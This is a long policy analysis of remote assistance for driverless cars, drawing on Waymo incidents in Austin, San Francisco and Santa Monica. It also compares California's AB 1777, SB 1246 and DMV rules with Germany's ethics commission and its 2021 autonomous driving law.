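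CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update. The school district had asked the company in November to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Unlike an agent answering a car's question, Waymo's managers had plenty of time to review this decision. They could look at past violations, weigh the loss of service against the danger, and change their minds the following week.

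When the NTSB announced its investigation in January, Waymo said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and that it was confident they do better than human drivers. Koopman's explicitly approximate calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* put Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither claim is easy to check, because a comparison requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus as well as how many violations it committed. Austin's school district recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, but Waymo gave no rate for either group in its statement to CBS News.

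He also points out that so many reports came from Austin because school buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas in Atlanta somebody had to see the car and report it. A remote agent who wrongly releases a car may never learn of the mistake, because the request ends when the car drives on. In Austin, the correction came from the school district's own evidence.

The federal inquiry widened in November 2026, when NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned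 blog post, adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. A recall query is not a finding of a defect. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for the January incident.

The Austin case suggests that NHTSA could look for other incidents caused by agents' wrong answers after Waymo's November update. The update stopped cars from giving too much weight to getting out of a bus's way, but it could not have corrected an agent who wrongly reported that there was no bus with active signals. If wrong answers did cause other incidents, Waymo would need to change how it frames questions, trains agents and handles their replies, as well as how its cars drive.

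### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

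Waymo gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which the Service Employees International Union later attached to a complaint against the company (*Appendix to Complaint*, 2026). Signals had begun to fail by noon, but this caused the cars no notable trouble. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. For almost an hour, cars waited in the streets for people to answer their requests while other people were still deciding whether to withdraw the fleet.

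Waymo's representative acknowledged at a hearing on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed that its data on stoppages was confidential, but three weeks later it disclosed that its cars had stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times in the affected area during the peak of the outage. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of those stops, and someone had to retrieve them after the rest.

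The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. At a hearing in March, city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The two figures appear to come from the same count, and "stoppages" is the more accurate description because one car could have stopped several times. Waymo says the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. The number of separate cars that stalled while waiting for an agent is therefore unknown.

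The effects on emergency services are clearer. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered them. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders did so at least twice. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the same surge in requests had slowed both its replies to cars and its answers on the hotline.

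Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account, in which the cars were following a cautious procedure that the company had not adapted to a much larger fleet. The software's design may still be partly to blame, because a car that waits in an intersection for permission depends on a quick answer, and its designers could have given it something safer to do when none came.

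In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether a car should count as Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so he considers Level 3 arguably the better label. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for that condition. Under the present definition, a stop in the lane can qualify, so a company may be able to call its cars Level 4 even if they need a person to get them out of the way.

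Smith also suspected poor management of the queue. Pictures from that evening showed some robotaxis blocking others, so the order in which agents dealt with them mattered. Freeing the car at the front might have released three more, but a system that treats each request separately cannot give that car priority. Smith was speculating before Waymo had published its explanation, but Waymo later told the city that it was introducing a form of triage.

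The company has also reduced the number of requests its cars send to people. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there cross dark intersections without sending one, and an internal alert goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. One human decision about a region replaces thousands about single intersections. This is a better use of people's time, because somebody can check with the power company before changing the setting. But a wrong setting would affect every car in the area at once.

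### How a queue of requests can overwhelm its agents

Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long an answer takes. Assumed rates can still illustrate why a moderate increase in requests may cause a very large delay. They are not an estimate of what happened in the blackout, which affected only one of Waymo's cities.

Suppose that 70 agents serve 3,000 cars, that each answer takes 30 seconds, and that a car stands still until it gets one. Each agent answers two requests a minute, so together they can handle:

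**70 agents × 2 answers = 140 requests a minute**

If each car requests help once every 30 minutes, about 100 requests arrive each minute. The agents are busy about 70% of the time, and cars seldom wait long. This assumed rate is plausible. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If its cars needed a remote session every four to five miles, as Cruise's did in 2023, they would send 80 to 100 requests a minute. Waymo's true rate may be much lower.

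Now suppose that something confuses the cars and each one asks after every 10 minutes of driving. At first 300 requests arrive each minute, more than twice what the agents can handle, and a queue builds up. Cars in the queue are not driving, so they send no new requests. The queue stops growing when the cars still moving produce exactly as many requests as the agents can answer:

**cars moving ÷ 10 minutes = 140 requests a minute, so 1,400 cars are moving**

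The other 1,600 cars are waiting for an answer or getting one. The agents release 140 cars a minute, so each car is stopped for about 11 minutes (1,600 ÷ 140), including 30 seconds of help.

| Driving time between requests | Time per answer | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | About 2,950 | About 50 | About 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 1,400 | 1,600 | About 11 minutes |
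| 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 2,800 | 200 | About 43 seconds |

Under these assumptions, the agents reach their limit when cars request help about every 21 minutes instead of every 30. The service appears to work well up to that point, but delays grow quickly beyond it. In practice, requests come in bunches, so queues would form somewhat earlier.

In the last row of the table, halving the time per answer removes almost all of the delay without hiring anyone. But an agent with 15 seconds has less time to rewind the video or look twice at a bus, and a company that measured its agents by speed would make mistakes like the one in Austin more likely. Hiring more agents avoids this, but keeping up with the higher rate would take about 143 agents, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Koopman argues that companies need a way to bring in extra remote staff quickly when an outage or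 earthquake affects many cars at once, and that more cautious rules about when cars ask for help will require a larger reserve.

Waymo's fleet had reached nearly 4,000 vehicles by June 2026, and the company reportedly plans to expand it to 20,000. At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty, unless the cars need help less often.

### Santa Monica: an emergency with no time for advice

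On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a line of stopped vehicles near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the vehicles and ran into the road, passing behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions no remote involvement before the impact. Afterwards, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived.

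No remote agent could have stopped the car in time. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. If it braked at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph took about 0.6 seconds. A round trip on Waymo's US link takes half that time, not counting the time an agent needs to look at the picture. Continuous remote monitoring would not have helped either, because the girl was hidden until she came out from between the vehicles.

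After the impact, the agent had a chance to look before the car moved again, because the car stopped in its lane almost at once and waited for directions. Cruise's car had driven off to pull over before anyone had checked where the pedestrian was. The difference in injuries also has other causes, above all the lower speed of this impact.

Waymo says that its peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the software's quick reaction made the impact much less severe. But the comparison assumes that the human driver approached at the same speed as the software. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have approached more slowly. The limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph zone ended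 only 40 feet (12 metres) before that point.

People can properly review how fast a car should pass a school at drop-off time. Engineers can set the speed months ahead, using data on how children behave, and a regulator can ask them to justify it. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week of the crash. The NTSB is also still investigating and did not assign a cause in its preliminary report.

### Whether advice amounts to control

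Waymo insists that its agents give advice and that the car remains in control. This is true in a literal sense, since agents in Michigan and the Philippines do not steer or brake, and the software can keep driving or stop regardless of what they answer. A blackout or dropped connection can strand a Waymo car, but it does not leave the car moving with nothing controlling it, as it might with a remotely driven car.

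Koopman thinks the distinction hides too much, and he would apply the word "driving" to any remote assistance in current systems that involves the vehicle's motion. In the San Francisco case, the assistant in effect decided that the car could enter the intersection on red. If a person behind the wheel had made that decision and caused a crash, people would call that person the driver. The same reasoning applies in Austin, where a stopped car made an illegal move after one word from an agent.

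One difficulty with his definition is that a driver can normally watch the road and correct a mistake, while Waymo's agent sees a short episode of a trip and answers a question somebody else has written. Calling the agent the driver could make them a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, blamed for faults in the question, the video or the software that accepted the answer. Koopman warns against blaming crashes on "semi-disposable remote assistants", especially those who live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happened.

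Both positions are partly right. Waymo's description establishes which part of the system operates the car, but what happened in Austin shows that an agent's error can still put someone in danger. A company can call an agent's answers "advice" and still treat each one as a safety-critical act, with records, checks and enough time to get it right.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired, in comments quoted by Futurism, that companies keep their remote operations quiet because openness would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". All seven companies refused to give Markey their intervention rates. Their refusal is consistent with her explanation, but also with wanting to keep staffing costs from competitors, which is closer to the reason Tesla gave.

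Even if the companies published those rates, a high one would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the software is weak, or that the company has set it to request help in any uncertain situation. Koopman warns that pressure to lower the number can make cars less safe, because they may not request help when they should. The car in Austin was right to request help, and a company eager to report fewer requests might have trained it to proceed without an answer. Regulators would learn more if they also knew how long and where cars wait for an answer, how often the answer is wrong, and how often the car acts on a wrong one.

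## California and other US jurisdictions: rules for remote staff and for people on board

Most American driving law is written for cars with a driver inside. Companies have largely set their own standards for the staff who advise driverless cars remotely. California has begun to write rules for this work. Its rules are strictest about emergencies, such as how quickly a company must answer a firefighter's call or send someone to move a stranded car, and much looser about whether remote assistants give cars correct advice.

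### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driving

The federal government regulates the vehicle. NHTSA writes national standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can order a recall if a design is defective. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws.

A driverless car blurs the division between vehicle and driver because its equipment does the driving. Remote assistants are even harder to classify because they are not part of the vehicle and, under SAE International's definitions, do not drive it.

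Federal law also restricts states through *pre-emption*. Once a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state cannot enforce a different standard for the same aspect. No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives or how its remote staff must work, so states have room to act, but a future standard could displace some of their rules. California's legislature seems to have had this risk in mind in 2026, when it declared in the findings at the start of its latest law that licensing drivers and controlling traffic are "matters of traditional state police power".

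### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect the fleet

The main duties in AB 1777, a 2024 California law, took effect on 1 July 2026. They apply to vehicles that run without a human operator on board. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces them along with the law that will replace them in 2028.

A company must run a free telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers whenever its vehicles are on public roads, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a voice link through which an official standing nearby can reach a person just as quickly. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. During the San Francisco blackout, one caller to Waymo's hotline waited 53 minutes, so the new limit is demanding. But it applies only to answering, and the law sets no deadline for getting the car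 out of the way.

The law also requires the person who answers the phone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which nobody could maintain for thousands of cars at once. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules that apply the law require awareness of "the autonomous vehicle", which a person could get by opening its camera feeds when the call comes in. Companies must also monitor the status of every car continuously, but software can do that. Neither duty requires a person to watch live video from each car, so a car that fails without requesting help may still go unnoticed.

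Emergency officials can also send a company an *emergency geofencing message*, which marks out an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in that time, so it could drive into a fire scene before the company broke any rule. The law does not say how soon cars already inside must leave. Still, people can make this decision well, because an official who knows where the fire is can close the area once instead of waving away each car.

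The DMV enforces these duties through permits. It may not renew a company's permit or let the company expand to new conditions unless the company certifies that it complies fully. This gives the company a strong reason to comply, although the company certifies its own compliance. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice link requirement and from this certification.

### Traffic tickets for an empty car

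A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket, but AB 1777 lets the officer send the manufacturer a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, which alleges that the car broke a traffic law while the ADS was driving. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), the manufacturer must give the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The manufacturer may dispute the allegation, and the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

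According to the trucking magazine Land Line, critics object that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass one on. Phil Ting, the law's author, expected the DMV to use the accumulated data to track safety and adjust permits. The DMV can do this under its new regulations. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV can demand information about traffic violations and risky behaviour, and that a company that does not answer may lose its permit.

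A notice records what the car did but may not record why. When a car acts on a remote assistant's advice, the ADS is still driving, so the company would receive a notice whether the software or the assistant made the mistake. If Waymo's school bus violation in Austin had happened in front of a California officer, the DMV would have had to ask further questions to learn that a person had answered "No".

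### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The California DMV adopted new regulations for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services.

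| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No standard |
| Training and certification | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
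| Fatigue | Company must explain how it will reduce it | No stated duty |
| Power to stop the car where it is | Required | Required |

Stricter rules for remote drivers make sense because their mistakes directly affect steering and braking. But assistants can also endanger people, as the Austin case showed. The rules address that risk mainly through training. Assistants may answer only the types of request that the company has trained and certified them to handle, so a company could set a special test for questions about school buses. The company designs the training and decides who passes. The requirements for assistants don't limit the rate of wrong answers or require the company to measure it.

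The DMV also requires a company to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time, but the rule sets no minimum number. A regulator who read such a description before the blackout could have asked what would happen if every car requested help at once.

Before running cars without a driver, a company must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It has to explain what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond and what data they see. It also has to give the average and maximum latency and describe the tests showing that the service can cope with them. Aurora and Tesla withheld latency figures from Markey, but they would have to give them to the DMV to run driverless vehicles in California. The state sets no upper limit on latency, so the DMV must judge whether each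 company's evidence is good enough.

Driverless test operators must report immobilised cars each month, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect. Because each report includes the vehicle identification number, the DMV can tell whether 100 reported stops involved 100 cars or ten cars that stopped repeatedly. Waymo's count of stoppages in the blackout did not show how many different cars had stopped.

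The rule on crash recordings is weaker. Test vehicles must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the rule sets no minimum for data from after it. The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian after the impact, so a recorder that stored only the required data would have missed the dragging. The DMV can request more data after a crash, but it can get only what the company has kept.

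The DMV can now restrict a company's permit when it finds a problem that does not justify suspension. It can reduce the fleet size, service area or hours, or require a test driver or support worker on board in certain conditions. It can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. After a fault like the one with school buses, it could keep a company's cars off the road at school times without closing the whole service.

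### SB 1246: technicians, warnings and fines

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements become operative on 1 July 2028. According to Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, cities wanted the bill because companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene when their cars crashed or blocked a street, so local emergency crews might have to deal with the cars themselves.

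The law creates the role of *local incident technician*. A company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that one of its cars is stuck or obstructing traffic, or when an emergency official asks for help. The technician must have the authority and ability to move or tow the car. The company may use its own employees or certain contractors, including tow firms that already work with public agencies.

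The law requires immediate dispatch but does not yet say when the technician must arrive. The DMV has until 1 July 2028 to adopt guidelines on reasonable arrival times, taking into account factors such as traffic, the severity of the incident and whether the area is urban or remote. These guidelines will largely determine how useful the technicians are, because a technician sent immediately from 40 miles away would still arrive too late to be much help to an ambulance crew.

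If a fault in software, communications or any other "shared operational system" immobilises many cars in one area, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars it cannot recover remotely. An overloaded queue for remote assistance would seem to count as such a fault, even if a power cut caused the overload. But the law applies only when a "substantial number" of cars are affected or likely to be, and it gives no figure, so a company could argue that it did not yet have to warn anyone.

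*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a penalty for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes. Under the statute, the 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, which may be well after the car first got in the way. In the blackout, one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. If its crew had waited 15 minutes before requesting a technician, only 25 would have counted and this penalty would not have applied. The city could still seek the smaller penalty for failing to dispatch a technician.

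City and county lawyers can bring these cases without waiting for the DMV, and the money goes to the local government. A court must consider the consequences and whether the company has done the same thing before. It may also consider causes outside the company's control.

| Duty | Time allowed | Starts | Enforcement | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials | 30 seconds | July 2026 | DMV permits | When the company must solve the problem |
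| Send cars away from an emergency area | 2 minutes to instruct them | July 2026 | DMV permits | When the cars must be gone |
| Pass on a notice of noncompliance | 72 hours | July 2026 | DMV follow-up | A fixed penalty |
| Staff remote support to respond to every request | "Immediately" | July 2028 | DMV permits | A limit in seconds; accuracy |
| Use remote drivers in the United States who hold a licence valid in California | While driving | July 2028 | No specific penalty; DMV issues their permits | Where remote assistants work |
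| Dispatch a local technician | Immediately | July 2028 | City or county lawsuit; up to $5,000 per violation | Arrival time, until the DMV sets guidelines |
| Warn local authorities of a fleet-wide failure | Immediately | July 2028 | City or county lawsuit; up to $5,000 per violation | How many cars count as "substantial" |
| Avoid obstructing emergency work | 30 minutes after a request for a technician | July 2028 | City or county lawsuit; up to $10,000 per vehicle | Shorter obstructions |

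Companies must also give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled obstructions and fleet-wide failures. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. Waymo at first treated its data on stoppages during the blackout as confidential, and these requirements would make that harder. The required records do not include how often remote assistants give wrong answers.

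### The staffing ratio that California dropped

The first draft of SB 1246 went much further than the final law. It required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three passenger vehicles, and all of these staff had to be in the United States and hold California licences. Technicians had to reach an incident within ten minutes. Amendments in May 2026 loosened the ratio to one for every five vehicles and doubled the technicians' time to 20 minutes (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). The final law contains neither number.

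Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February. It would have needed 1,000 agents at a ratio of one agent for every three cars, or 600 at one for every five. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio treats remote drivers and remote assistants alike and ignores how often the cars send requests for help. It also criticises a ten-minute deadline that would apply regardless of traffic or distance.

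The objection to a ratio of one remote assistant to three cars is a good one. If each car needed 30 seconds of help after every 30 minutes of driving, an assistant would be busy about 5% of the time. Even if each car needed help after every ten minutes, the figure would be only about 14%. The ratio would provide a large reserve of staff for emergencies, but most of them would spend their shifts waiting. However, even one to three could be dangerous if a remote driver had to handle several moving cars at once.

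An inspector can check a ratio by counting people, which is an advantage over the wording that replaced it. The final law requires companies to have enough staff for remote drivers or assistants to "immediately respond" to every request for support. It excuses a company when wider telecommunications failures outside its control cut off a car's mobile connection, but not when there is an ordinary surge in requests. Read strictly, this would require enough staff for the busiest minute of the year. But the law sets no limit in seconds, so a company and the DMV could disagree about whether a 40-second wait counts as an immediate response.

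The law also requires the company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it forecasts. If the company underestimates how many cars will need remote help during a blackout, it could meet the requirement and still leave cars stranded.

The location rule also became narrower. The legislature's findings say that people who give cars "remote input" must be in the United States to avoid long communication delays, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines, whose location Markey's office criticised, are remote assistants, so SB 1246 does not require the company to move them. Tesla told Markey that its remote driving staff are in Austin and Palo Alto, which already meets the requirement.

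The omission matters more for knowledge of traffic law than for latency. According to the findings, assistants must understand the state's traffic laws. The DMV's rules require a valid licence but don't specify which country must issue it, so the company's training has to teach assistants those laws.

### Federal pressure without a federal rule

*California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a Holland & Knight article published by Legal 500, reports that on 8 July the federal regulator NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". The agency cited cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and told developers to make fixing this a priority.

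The letter added no 30-second limit or similar duty. NHTSA warned that it would keep using its enforcement powers against developers who ignored serious safety problems. Those powers are easier to apply to a software fault, such as a failure to recognise a fire hose, than to a staffing shortage, where the car behaves as designed but the company has too few people to respond to its requests for help.

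On 3 September the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles covering fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The strategy creates no binding duties, but in it the department promises an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on performance standards for automated driving systems. This is an early step in which an agency asks for comments before it drafts a rule. A final standard could be years away, and how much state law it displaced would depend on its wording. A federal rule on how cars detect emergency vehicles would conflict with a different state rule on the same point, but would be much less likely to affect a state's decision about who may hold a remote driver's permit.

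In August 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced H.R. 10033 in Congress. The bill would require standard guides for emergency crews and a 24-hour hotline, and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles support responders. Holland & Knight expects no action on it in the current Congress, although lawmakers could fold it into a later transport funding bill. If they do, California's companies might get one national standard in place of the state's. Cities would then want to know whether they could still go to court themselves, since a hotline without local penalties would give them less than SB 1246 does.

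### Whether someone should have to be in the vehicle

California normally requires a person on board only in the first stage of testing. A company developing a light vehicle must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can apply to test without one. It must then drive another 50,000 miles without a test driver before it can apply to run a driverless service. For heavy goods vehicles, each stage requires 500,000 miles.

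In California, test drivers need a DMV permit, a good driving record and training that includes time behind the wheel with an experienced driver. The training must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. These requirements cover some of what Arizona left to Uber. But the rules on test drivers' qualifications and training do not require a second person in the car or a camera that detects inattention. Only drivers of heavy vehicles have limits on their hours. California asks companies how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, but these rules contain no matching requirement for test drivers who watch a car for a whole shift. Pennsylvania's guidance after the Tempe crash dealt with inattention more directly.

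Unions have sought a permanent requirement for a person on board heavy lorries. Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks* reports that Governor Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have barred large driverless lorries from the state's roads. In April 2026 the DMV opened the way for companies to test and deploy them. The Teamsters, a union representing lorry drivers, called the decision "reckless", promised legal action and said that the legislature should decide on a change this large. The complaint has some force because the legislature had twice voted to bar these lorries, but the governor's veto is also part of lawmaking.

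The union openly cites jobs as well as safety in its case. Having one person per vehicle would preserve far more work than remote assistance does. A society may reasonably decide to slow job losses, but that reason would hold even if driverless vehicles never crashed, so it should not count as evidence that they are unsafe.

The safety argument for having a person on board is strongest when a vehicle is stuck. During the blackout, someone in the driver's seat could have moved a stalled taxi out of an ambulance's way as soon as the crew asked. That person would also answer to local police on the spot, so officers wouldn't need to phone the company or wait for a technician. Cities have a fair claim here, because they bear the consequences when a company's cars block their crews.

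The argument is weaker for preventing crashes, because an attendant who rarely has to act will lose attention just as a safety driver does. A person on board who can take control may also make some of the human driving mistakes that an ADS might avoid.

Companies and disability advocates also argue that paying a person to ride in every taxi would raise fares, which could deprive blind people of an affordable way to travel alone. Other disabled passengers may benefit from having a person on board. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need help boarding or securing the chair, which a remote assistant cannot provide. This work requires different skills from watching the road, and a law that required "a person on board" would not guarantee that the person had either set of skills.

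A local technician costs much less than an attendant in every vehicle and can move a stuck car, the most useful thing an attendant does in an emergency, but only if the technician arrives soon. In a dense city, the DMV could require a short arrival time and still let companies run taxis without attendants. The case for keeping someone in a heavy lorry is stronger on a remote motorway, where help may be an hour away.

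## Germany: from an ethics commission to a supervisor named in law

California regulates mainly how fast remote assistants respond and leaves most of their training to the companies. German law requires every driverless vehicle in regular operation to have a *technical supervisor*, a person with a technical qualification and legal duties. It also prescribes how manufacturers' software must rank people, animals and property when it cannot avoid all harm. That ranking follows the work of an ethics commission that reported four years before the law was passed.

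### Fourteen people and twenty rules

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission, which first met on 30 September 2016. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules, the reasoning behind them and some points on which the members could not agree.

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included law professors, philosophers, a computer scientist, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of the national consumer federation and the president of the ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club. A Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development were also members. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists, although several of the rules protect people outside the car.

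The commission accepted automated driving on one main condition, that it promise less harm than human driving. Some risk could remain as long as the overall balance was positive. For crashes that the vehicle cannot avoid, the rules say:

- Protecting human life comes first, so the vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.
- The software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
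- It must not offset victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

Other rules concern the person at the wheel. It must be clear at every moment whether the human or the system is in control, and the vehicle should keep a record of each handover. Designers must make sudden emergency handovers virtually unnecessary. In an emergency, the vehicle must reach a safe condition without human help.

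### Why the commission would not standardise dilemmas

The commission used "dilemma" to mean a situation in which the vehicle must cause one of two evils and no trade-off between them is acceptable. In its example, a highly automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can either drive towards them or go over the cliff with its occupant.

A human driver would decide on the spot whether to accept his own death, but in an automated car a programmer would have decided for him earlier, in general terms and without knowing the particular situation. The commission thought that people would then no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death, even if the programmer had chosen correctly. It also worried that the state could use software to prescribe the right answer to everyone.

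A second argument came from criminal law. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may still find that he was not culpable. The court decides this afterwards, when it knows the special circumstances. A programmer would have to write such a judgment as a rule beforehand, when nobody knows those circumstances or what the people in danger will do.

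The commission was less strict about property. It admitted that putting people before property could have bad results, for example if a damaged road tanker spilled oil or the loss of equipment cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases. Its objection to general rules was therefore partly a matter of degree, since it accepted an imperfect rule about objects but rejected one that chose between human lives.

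The commission found it harder to decide whether cars may be programmed to reduce the number of victims. It followed a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But the commission thought software written in advance was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Programming that minimises injuries could be acceptable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand but is in everyone's interest when the decision is made.

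This condition is hard to meet, because software that cut total injuries would still fail if it moved some risk from motorists to cyclists. The members also disagreed about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the vehicle can save only some of them. They leaned towards losing as few lives as possible but reached no consensus and asked for further study.

One difficulty with leaving dilemmas unstandardised is that the car will still do something. If it finds no safe path and brakes in its lane, it follows a rule that an engineer chose, perhaps without thinking of it as an ethical one. The commission's best answer is that the important decisions come earlier. It wanted vehicles to drive defensively enough that critical situations do not arise. People can decide months ahead how fast a car should approach a blind bend. On the hillside road, a car braking at 8 metres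 per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about four from 30 km/h.

### What Parliament took over

The German cabinet adopted an action plan to carry out the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the federal government's bill for what became the 2021 Act, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first in defined areas. The Act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. A 2022 ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, supplied the details.

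| Commission's rule, 2017 | German law since 2021–22 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human life before animals and property | Section 1e(2): the system must weigh the harms and give human life the highest priority | Very little |
| No distinction by personal features | Section 1e(2): no weighting by personal characteristics when human lives are unavoidably at risk | Very little |
| Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Ordinance: people outside the vehicle must not rank below its occupants | Equal ranking is enough |
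| The vehicle reaches a safe condition by itself | Section 1e(2): the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself | A technical supervisor now has duties after the stop |
| Less harm than human driving | Ordinance: tests must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones | Manufacturers have to justify their choice of tests |
| No offsetting of victims, though reducing their number may be justifiable | Section 1e(2) does not mention numbers | Left open |
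| An independent public agency should learn from accidents | No new agency | The federal vehicle authority monitors the market |

The lack of a rule on numbers matters most for programmers. A manufacturer's software may not prefer a younger pedestrian to an older one, but section 1e(2) does not specify whether it may steer towards one person to avoid three. The commission had failed to agree on part of this question, so Parliament had no settled answer to adopt.

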